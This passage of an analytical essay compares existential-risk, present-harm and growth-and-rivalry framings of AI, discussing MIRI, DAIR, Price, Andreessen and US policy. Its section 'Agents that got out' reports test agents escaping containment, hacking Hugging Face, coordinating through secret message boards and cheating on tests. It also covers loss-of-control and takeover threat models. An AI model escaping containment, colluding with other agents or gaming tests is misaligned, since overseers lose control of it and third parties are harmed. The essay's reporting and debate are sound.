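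Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his estimate after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, found that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were about to list on the stock market. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan would be poor marketing, but being sincere doesn't make his guess more accurate.

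### Experts and a worldwide ban

The longer texts leave it to technical experts to judge whether a system is safe. The pause letter's signatories want labs and independent experts to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking that everyone follows them. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a safe solution, because so many people have reasons to oversell their own proposals. The programme would have to be "run by, and only answerable to, experts" who were willing to reject every proposal if necessary, and MIRI thinks too few such experts exist.

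Relying on experts fits poorly with the letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders, since voters would not have chosen the experts either. It is easier to defend when the question is whether a system is safe, just as nobody votes on whether a bridge will stand. The defence is weaker when the question is how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes, because engineers have no special authority on that.

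The framing also depends on countries cooperating. MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would require governments to track advanced chips and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. It also wants them to build an "off switch", the systems needed to shut projects down. MIRI argues that no country could safely win the race, because a superintelligence built by a democracy would kill its citizens along with everybody else. This directly opposes the growth-and-rivalry framing. Some people in the industry have asked for something milder. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the most advanced AI research.

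### Extinction without longtermism

The existential-risk framing can rest on concern for living people alone, though critics often treat it as longtermism applied to AI. The earlier example showed that Policy B can come first on that basis, and Hubinger's estimate makes the case much stronger. Nearly everyone whom AI might kill in the next ten years is already alive, and a 10 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion of them comes to 800 million expected deaths. A policy that removed a thousandth of the danger would be worth 800,000 lives, or 80 times as much as repairing the benefits system.

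Longtermism matters more when the risk is small or preventing it requires large sacrifices. Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future can justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny cut in risk, but someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh the danger against what AI might do for them. This affects how they would judge MIRI's proposed ban, because MIRI thinks that solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Most people now living would die before the ban was lifted, and would miss any good superintelligence could have done them. If the risk is above 90 per cent, the ban is still an easy choice. At 1 per cent, a seriously ill person who cares only about the living might reasonably oppose it, while a longtermist would probably still support it.

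### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the framing comes from a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope technology will transform human life, for instance by greatly extending it or merging people with machines. Rationalism here means an online community interested in clear reasoning and AI, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) argues that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and that their followers use the threat of extinction to justify expensive and dangerous projects.

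Torres tells Hendrix that the profit motive explains most of what fossil fuel companies do but half or less of what the AI companies do. In Torres's account, DeepMind's founders started the company because they already believed that superintelligence would bring either utopia or, by default, destruction, and Google saw the chance of profit later. The account is partly first-hand, since Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and worked on AI safety, but it also comes from someone who left.

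Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared, complains to Hendrix that the movement treats any failure to reach its utopia as a dystopia. The complaint has some merit. Grba points out that Bostrom, in his 2002 essay on existential risk, counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a peaceful and fair world that never developed advanced technology would be a disaster, which is hard to accept unless you share the transhumanist ideal. People who reject the ideal can drop that part of the definition and still worry that AI will kill everyone.

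The bundle has its own critics. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka of the rationalist forum LessWrong says that he has never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, go further and call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that ignores how far its members' beliefs contradict each other. This is a serious problem, because the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. Shared ancestry can't explain why they disagree or settle which of them is right. Some supporters of the existential-risk framing also don't fit the ancestry they are assigned. The pause letter has a footnote that lists eugenics, along with human cloning, among the dangerous technologies that society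 has "hit pause on". The footnote doesn't disprove a claim about intellectual ancestry, but it is not what you would expect from people trying to revive eugenics.

The charge is stronger as a complaint about the framing's effects. Coxon said that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", which suggests that fear of extinction can drive people to build the thing they fear. That is a good reason to distrust the inference from "this could kill everyone" to "so we should build it first", which MIRI rejects even though it shares the fear.

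### What 81 papers left out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature on extinction or loss of control through AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 159 records in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science, which came to 188 after they removed duplicates. From the abstracts, they kept the 110 that seemed to be mainly about existential risk and AI, and after reading those in full they kept 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet.

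Bareis and colleagues found many papers that saw AI as humanity's competitor and treated success at games as a sign of general ability. A considerable share tied loss of control to states such as consciousness or sentience, often without evidence that machines could have them. Many put numbers on future events, which they think makes guesses seem objective. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. One exception was a paper in which Thorstad argued that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits and falling returns on research.

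Bareis and colleagues give few counts for these patterns, mostly writing "many" papers or "almost no" papers. To find out how common each fault was, a reader would have to go through the 81 papers, though the researchers have published the list. The sample is a bigger limitation, because their search left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate this debate.

*The Problem* was not in the sample, but it is a useful test of their criticisms. The complaint about games applies, since MIRI moves quickly from Go and chess to science and war, but the complaint about consciousness does not, because MIRI states that an AI can pursue goals without human-like desires or emotions. MIRI also pays little attention to material limits in its forecast of the danger. It writes that adding computing power is sometimes "just a matter of connecting" more chips, but the ban it proposes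 relies on governments being able to track those chips. Both could be true if the chips are easy to use and hard to make, but then a shortage could also slow the progress MIRI forecasts.

Thorstad's objection has become harder to defend. In September 2026, the International Business Times reported Hubinger's statement that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves faster than Anthropic had expected, and Anthropic's August assessment mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration". Neither proves that there is no ceiling on this improvement.

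Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence does not support that conclusion, because it shows only that a group of papers argued badly for a danger that someone else might argue for well.

They also claim that close ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped to move "the AI X-risk agenda" ("X-risk" is short for existential risk) to the centre of American policymaking. They cite no source and offer no supporting statement from Vance. The claim also doesn't fit Andreessen's views. His 2023 manifesto attacks efforts to slow AI as a form of murder, and the sentence that makes the claim calls him a "tech accelerationist". Perhaps they mean the belief that AI will soon be immensely powerful, which Andreessen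 and MIRI share. But MIRI concludes that governments must stop the technology, while Andreessen concludes that they must not interfere with it. If a critic counts both as the same agenda, no policy a government adopts could disprove the charge.

### Whose worst case

Another charge is that extinction is a worry for people in rich countries, who are secure enough to have time for it. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue more carefully, in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, that what people regard as the worst case depends on their idea of intelligence, which differs between cultures. Someone who thinks in terms of Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, would describe intelligence quite differently from an American AI developer. The paper's own "more realistic" worst case is that rich countries and their companies write the rules for AI, and poorer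 countries import those rules along with the technology.

Extinction would not spare poorer countries, where most of the world's people live. A parent with a sick child and no clinic nearby has good reason to worry less about AI because other dangers are more urgent, but that doesn't make the danger from AI imaginary. The charge is more convincing when applied to the remedy. Few governments can track advanced chips or shut down an AI laboratory, so those few would probably design the ban and decide when to lift it. The list of prominent signatories published with the pause letter includes few people with an African affiliation, among them Jinan Nimkur of the Nigerian Institute of Science Laboratory Technology and Johann Rohwer of Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Supporters of a ban have a practical reason to fix this, because a ban has to cover the whole world to work and therefore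 needs the consent of countries that companies racing to build AI can ignore.

### The low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that people who dismiss the danger have misunderstood how to handle risk. Price is a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and signed the pause letter. His principle is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many people for heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts require strong evidence before convicting, because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

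Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, and the explosion killed all seven crew. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price says that an AI that could kill everyone should meet a much stricter standard, and suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit.

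Price's essay criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price replies that the editors would have needed to be extremely confident that the danger was negligible, and that they had no expertise to justify such confidence. To the objection that nobody can calculate the odds, he answers that people who manage risks nearly always have to rely on rough expert judgements. To the worry that anything could then be forbidden because of a tiny probability of disaster, he replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

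The argument works well for research and inspection, which cost very little compared with 8 billion deaths. Price's aviation figure is much more demanding. Hardly anyone who worries about extinction thinks that developers could get the risk of a superintelligence below one in 10 million, so the limit would amount to a ban. The pause letter's signatories make a similar demand when they ask developers to ensure that powerful systems are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A few unnecessary inspections after a false alarm would do little damage, but a long worldwide ban could lead to many deaths if AI would have produced better medicines. The probability of extinction needed to justify a response should therefore rise with the expense and harm it could cause, and a probability that easily justifies paying for inspectors may not justify stopping the technology.

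### Agents that got out

The framing's supporters have gained some evidence since they wrote the pause letter in 2023. Axios notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged today's systems incapable of causing a loss of control. To do that, an AI would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching outside systems and resisting shutdown.

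In 2026, AI agents did some of these things on a small scale. CBS News reports that in July OpenAI was testing two models in an isolated environment when one of them hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* adds that the agents took thousands of steps to break out, worked together, and were loose on the internet for several days. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had also carried out hacks.

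These incidents make it hard to call evading oversight a purely imaginary problem, but they do not show that the agents wanted to be free. Tom's Hardware describes agents cooperating to cheat on tests, which suggests that they were trying to get a good score. This roughly fits MIRI's argument that an agent persistently pursuing a goal will treat restrictions as obstacles. But the companies found out and could improve their tests, so they had more than one chance with systems at this level. MIRI would reply that we can learn little about an agent capable of taking over from one too weak to do so. Hubinger, despite his 10 per cent estimate, still describes the risk from current models as low.

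Both news reports say that the OpenAI system "went rogue", which puts the blame on the model. It would be just as accurate to say that OpenAI ran a dangerous test, the containment failed, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result. People who fear extinction need that description too, because only the companies can improve the containment.

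## What the present-harm framing assumes

Supporters of the present-harm framing blame companies and governments for the damage AI systems do, and some thought the pause letter shifted that blame onto the software. Four researchers made this objection on 31 March 2023, three days after the letter appeared. They were already known as critics of large language models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had asked whether such models could be too big. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that produces likely sequences of words without meaning anything by them. They also warned that the environmental damage from bigger models would fall on marginalised communities that were least likely to benefit.

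The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, published the four researchers' reply to the letter. DAIR (2023) listed three harms that were already happening. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few firms. Synthetic media, or software-generated text, images and video, reproduce "systems of oppression" and make reliable information harder to find. Power is also becoming more concentrated, which makes society less equal.

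The four researchers named people who they thought should have a say in decisions about AI: immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to follow dress rules, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They did not want to leave those decisions to tech leaders or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and they wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products put out.

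DAIR went too far in claiming that the letter calling for a pause in AI training addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's questions about jobs, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), concern workers. DAIR also agreed with the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, which would address one of the three harms it accused the signatories of ignoring. The signatories did leave out the exploited workers and the people whose data the companies had taken.

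### Victims, causes and blame

Each group on DAIR's list contains people whom a journalist could find and interview. The existential-risk framing concerns a larger group, all of humanity, but the harm hasn't happened yet, so nobody can describe having suffered it. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, made a moral version of this point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". That may explain who joins which campaign, but it doesn't show that the people AI is already hurting have less to fear from a catastrophe, which would kill them too.

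DAIR traces the harms to the profit motive and to existing inequality more than to careless engineering. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) more bluntly locates the problem in "capital relations", meaning who owns AI. Blaming structural causes makes it harder to hold individual builders accountable. If competition drives every company to cut corners, punishing one of them mostly makes room for the next, and its managers can say that a rival would have done the same. DAIR's solution is to regulate them all, which removes that excuse. The pause letter's signatories also wanted governments to step in if the labs would not stop, although the Indian Express columnist says they wanted the industry to regulate itself.

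"Builders" is also too narrow for DAIR's examples. A government decides who may cross a border, regardless of who made the cameras, and the Dutch tax authority chose to act on its program's scores. The reply's opening summary is more accurate because it blames the people and corporations that deploy the systems.

Those examples also have little to do with models like GPT-4, the subject of the letter. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term itself because it lumps together protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots, which she thinks is part of the sales pitch. DAIR's list combines border surveillance and chatbots in much the same way. In each case, though, someone with power over the people on the list adopted a system without asking them. That is a good reason to list them together, but it is a complaint more about power than about AI.

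How people describe software can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to verbs such as "think" and "ignore" because these verbs present the program as the actor and hide the people who built or used it. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and then try to convince people that it understood something.

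The Indian Express columnist objects to calling OpenAI's programs "agents", but describes them as having escaped, coordinated and attacked a website. It's difficult to explain what happened at Hugging Face without such verbs. Using them doesn't have to excuse the company, just as saying that a dog bit someone doesn't have to excuse its owner.

### Five kinds of harm

Researchers have produced more detailed lists than DAIR's three broad harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, gathered 172 articles and frameworks by searching a database of computing research for terms such as "algorithmic harm", following the citations and adding reports from other organisations. Two researchers recorded how each source described harm, and the team grouped the descriptions into five categories. Sociotechnical harms come from the technology and the society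 around it together.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system repeats demeaning or false beliefs about a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned mostly Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds money, housing, work or services from disadvantaged people | Recruitment software ranks men's CVs above other people's |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers |
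| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or helps one person to abuse another | A woman with a controlling ex-boyfriend found that someone else had connected to her car through its app |
| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Bots give the impression that most people hold an opinion when few do |

The same event can belong in several rows. The Dutch authority caused an allocative harm when it stopped the Jansens' allowance, and its disproportionate suspicion of ethnic minorities was arguably a representational harm.

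Shelby and colleagues list "loss of agency or control" as a type of interpersonal harm, meaning that a person loses some control over their own life. Their example is someone at work whose photo app suddenly showed a picture of their dead mother. This is unrelated to the loss of control that Bengio and Hinton fear. The list has no category for human extinction because the team collected harms that computing researchers had already described in these terms.

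The societal category challenges the assumption that harms have identifiable victims. Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences", but say that people often feel societal harms only indirectly and that these harms need not come from a single incident. Nobody can say, for example, which voter a bot misled, so these harms are about as hard to trace to particular victims as many risks are. Yet two of DAIR's three harms, polluted information and concentrated power, are societal.

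### Labour and power since 2025

A taxonomy does not show how common each harm is. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Emily Bender told KIRO 7 that regulators should pay attention to harms to the environment, workers, education and healthcare (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). Evidence on two of DAIR's original complaints, exploited workers and concentrated power, is uneven.

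Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) quotes a report of a study of about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. People who used AI saved an average of 3 per cent of their time, and only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gains reached their pay. The time-saving figure is probably out of date because the study predates today's agents. The pay figure matters more to DAIR's case. If workers receive less than a tenth of the gain, better tools could leave them further behind.

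Workers have also begun to fight over the terms. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter by Bender and Hanna, reported in April 2026 that ProPublica newsroom staff walked out for 24 hours because managers would not rule out AI-related layoffs. The walkout shows that staff feared layoffs, not that AI had caused any. Neither case involves the workers DAIR singled out, who filter disturbing output.

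The evidence on power is stronger, and much of it comes from the companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but a university would have to, and few could afford to.

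Outsiders also know only what the companies let them know. The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced models, spent part of the autumn studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

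DAIR wanted companies to disclose model designs, a demand on which the two framings conflict. People who fear a race to superintelligence have reason to support the redactions, because publishing the details might make every lab faster, while people who fear that a few firms have too much power have reason to oppose them. A regulator could read the evidence in private, but that would only partly satisfy either side.

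### Parrots and proofs

DAIR's reply described the pause letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. That was a defensible judgement about the systems on sale in March 2023, but the signatories were asking about systems that did not exist yet, and the judgement is much harder to defend now.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of models' "time horizons", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

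Two of the four researchers, Gebru and Bender, had returned to the subject in September in an article for MIT Technology Review, translated into Turkish as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*. They still call superintelligence fictional, and they blame the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI had also announced that its model Astra had solved mathematical problems open for at least a decade. Gebru and Bender answer that mathematicians who were at first astonished later found the results less original than they had looked, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. Those complaints may be justified, but they concern originality and credit, and METR's measurements don't depend on them.

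Gebru and Bender make a better point about why the companies concentrate on mathematics and programming. Software can check the answers in both fields, so companies can tune their systems without paying people to judge each output. METR's results fit this explanation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

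Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies they succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Naam is probably right that the charts overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office. But even he calls the abilities impressive, and OpenAI's success rate on those tasks has doubled from 23 per cent in March.

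People who still use the word "parrot" may say that skill was never the issue. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the 2021 passage line by line and takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. Proving a theorem doesn't refute that claim, because a program could prove one without intending to communicate anything. But this narrow reading also means the claim can't rebut warnings of extinction. MIRI's argument requires that a system pursue goals competently, not that it mean what it says. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused damage whether or not there was any intention behind their messages.

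The Philosophical Salon blames the parrot idea for a "denialism" that held language models to be useless, a position it now finds untenable. That is fair to some of the idea's admirers but less fair to the 2021 paper, in which Bender and colleagues acknowledged that large models had improved on various tasks. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* makes a similar charge against people who dismiss the danger. Its main example is the Hugging Face attack, in which some 1,200 agents coordinated through message boards they had secretly built. The magazine advises readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation, and DAIR would agree about the regulation.

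Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* sides with the critics and argues that the right response to warnings like Hubinger's is to challenge their framing rather than their probabilities. It quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed", with industry insiders treated as authorities and critics as mere sceptics. The complaint has some force, since building a model does not qualify anyone to forecast its effects on society. But if the probability of extinction really is above 10 per cent, the risk is unacceptable however it is framed.

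In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender also says that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, because both treat all-powerful AI as inevitable and imminent. This describes some company executives well, but not MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban and would have little reason to want one if it thought superintelligence was inevitable.

Most of what DAIR asked for doesn't depend on AI being weak. Gebru and Bender want prosecutors to go after OpenAI for creating software that hacked another company, and they think talk of "rogue models" helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. Holding it responsible is more urgent if its software is powerful. Concerns about labour and corporate power also become more urgent, because an employer who can replace staff has more leverage over them, and a firm gains more from owning more capable systems.

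The advice that relies on the danger being fictional fails. Gebru and Bender describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of superintelligence as well-meaning but misguided. They may have other reasons to oppose it, but they can no longer safely rely on the claim that "there is no such thing."

### Harms that nobody records

Supporters of the present-harm framing use documented injury as their standard of evidence, though they have never applied it strictly. The 2021 paper was about the "possible risks" of language models, and Shelby and colleagues want their taxonomy to help designers anticipate harm. In both cases, the expected harms are injuries that people have already suffered, recurring in new places. Predicting harm this way is far more reliable than guessing at unprecedented events, but it has the same weakness as the rule that valued Policy B at zero.

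Even among present harms, the standard favours people who know what happened to them. Shelby and colleagues mention advertisers who use race to decide who sees housing adverts, and a family that never saw the advert would not know there was anything to report. The Jansens could describe every demand the tax authority sent them, but they could not have known about the score. Somebody with access to the records had to connect the two, and companies and governments usually control the records.

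Documentation also depends on where researchers look. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the literature they reviewed mostly reflects Eurocentric worldviews, that it leaves out vital work by community campaigners, and that scholars may not yet recognise many types of harm. They add that a taxonomy can divert attention from harms outside it. The present-harm framing may therefore leave out people who lose jobs in countries with few AI researchers, just as it leaves out people who haven't been born.

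### Saying no

DAIR rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to AI. It argued that the race towards ever larger models is a set of decisions, not a "preordained path", and that people should build machines that work for them. This is a demand for a choice over the technology, which leaves room for accepting some of it. Bender has since taken a firmer position. Her newsletter urged readers in April 2026 to refuse to let their doctors record them, and in August Bender (2026) promoted an essay on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for resistance to AI.

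A town that refuses a data centre decides for the residents who wanted the jobs too, whereas a patient who refuses to be recorded decides for herself, and the main consequence is that her doctor may have to take notes. Gebru and Bender have good reasons to think many towns should refuse, including asthma among people who live nearby, higher electricity bills and heavy water use, but the residents still have to settle it among themselves.

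Refusal is also hard to reconcile with the taxonomy's category of quality-of-service harm, which people can suffer only if they want the service to work. One speaker whose voice technology kept failing told researchers that it had to change because it did not feel inclusive. This person was asking for a better product. Bender could reply that a better product would bring more surveillance, and she might be right, but the speaker should get to weigh that. The right to refuse matters most where people cannot walk away, as with a border check or a benefits claim.

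### Speaking for other people

The researchers who wrote the reply wanted the people most affected to have a say but did not quote any of them. Bender was a linguistics professor, and Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, an AI company. Eight of the eleven researchers behind the taxonomy listed Google as an employer. None of this makes their conclusions wrong, but if money from Silicon Valley is a reason to discount academics who worry about extinction, DAIR can't ignore it among the people who study harm.

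A group's members may also disagree. A worker with post-traumatic stress from filtering violent text might want counselling and better pay, while a colleague wants the whole industry to close, and a third mostly fears losing the job. Any institute that speaks for "data workers" has to choose one of these views or ignore the differences. Their experience gives all three an authority on what the work does to a person that no researcher has. They can't learn from it what AI systems will be able to do in five years, and they may reasonably not care.

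The Data Workers' Inquiry, which has links to DAIR (Techtonic lists them together), tries to do better by bringing in data workers as researchers who lead inquiries in their own workplaces. They can choose the questions, which is a good deal more than appearing in somebody else's list. But they don't represent colleagues who never took part, and colleagues who dislike their findings can't vote them out. The ProPublica staff who walked out in April had a simpler claim to be heard, because they were speaking about their own jobs.

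## Framings of growth, national rivalry and political bias

Supporters of the existential-risk and present-harm framings disagree about which dangers matter most, but nearly all of them want governments to restrain AI companies. In the growth-and-rivalry framing, restraint is the danger. Since 2025 the US government has added the complaint that AI systems are slanted against conservatives. Entman's four functions separate the three arguments:

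| Function | Growth | Rivalry | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Cures and wealth that never arrive | Another country leads in AI | Chatbots favour the left |
| Cause | Regulators and pessimists | Rules that slow American companies | Developers who build in progressive views |
| Moral judgement | Delay kills people | Americans deserve to win | The state should not pay for partisan machines |
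| Remedy | Free markets | Repeal the rules | Contracts that require neutrality |

### Slowing AI as murder

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argues that only new technology can dependably make people richer, because population growth is slowing and natural resources are limited. He thinks free markets produce technology best because no planner knows enough to direct it. He also expects AI to speed up progress and save lives, so he holds anyone who slows it responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* quotes his conclusion that such deaths are "a form of murder".

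Andreessen thinks AI can prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that his case would have been powerful if he had stopped there.

The argument has the same form as the case for Policy B. Both use a forecast of what AI will do to estimate possible future losses to people nobody can identify. The argument also passes the counterfactual test of harm, since a patient may die for lack of a drug that AI would have found. But murder requires killing someone, and a regulator who delays a product to test it has not killed the patient. By Andreessen's standard, an investor who buys a yacht instead of funding AI research would also be guilty of murder.

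The same calculation can also favour delay. If AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save more people than it killed if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, because 0.075 per cent of 8 billion people is also 6 million. Someone who thinks the risk is zero should oppose the delay, and someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent might well support it. Andreessen gives no estimate in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" among his enemies, along with "tech ethics" and "sustainability", though he says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

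Gary Marcus replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that he too was a techno-optimist and had founded two AI companies, and that optimism means working on the risks. Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites, told 404 Media that they had objected to working in factories for lower and lower wages, not to machines as such. An economy can grow while the workers whom a machine replaces get poorer, so an argument from growth alone doesn't account for them, and neither does Andreessen's count of lives saved.

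Andreessen's firm has not dropped the argument. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-released their 2023 conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on New Year's Day.

### Leadership as the goal

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Donald Trump signed three days after he returned to office, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which Trump had already revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. It also gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite its rules on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump's order never uses the words "risk" or "harm", and it uses "safe"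 only when citing the title of Biden's order.

Trump also asked for an action plan, which his officials published in July 2025. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* presents AI as a "race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. The plan recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The White House still presents the plan as its strategy, alongside orders as recent as June 2026.

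These texts combine appeals to growth and national rivalry, but the two framings differ in whose lives matter. In Andreessen's argument, lives matter wherever they are saved, so a cancer drug from Shanghai is as good as one from Boston, but in a race for dominance the Shanghai drug is a sign of losing. American limits on chip exports are meant to hold back Chinese AI, so by Andreessen's reasoning they must also cause deaths.

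The best reason to care who wins is that the leading country may gain a military advantage, and a country that stops alone would give its rivals that advantage. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a weaker one to the worldwide ban that MIRI wants, which would bind rivals too. But the administration also resists international limits. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, urged the UN Security Council in September 2026 to avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Officials may doubt that China would keep its word. Even so, a government that cites the race as its reason not to slow down, and won't discuss limits with its rivals, is helping to keep the race going.

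### The safety institute's two new names

Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

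Lutnick did not end the testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. "Demonstrable" sounds like a standard of evidence, but his examples fit national security better. A standard of evidence might exclude loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. It doesn't explain why his examples leave out discrimination, which the Dutch parents could demonstrate.

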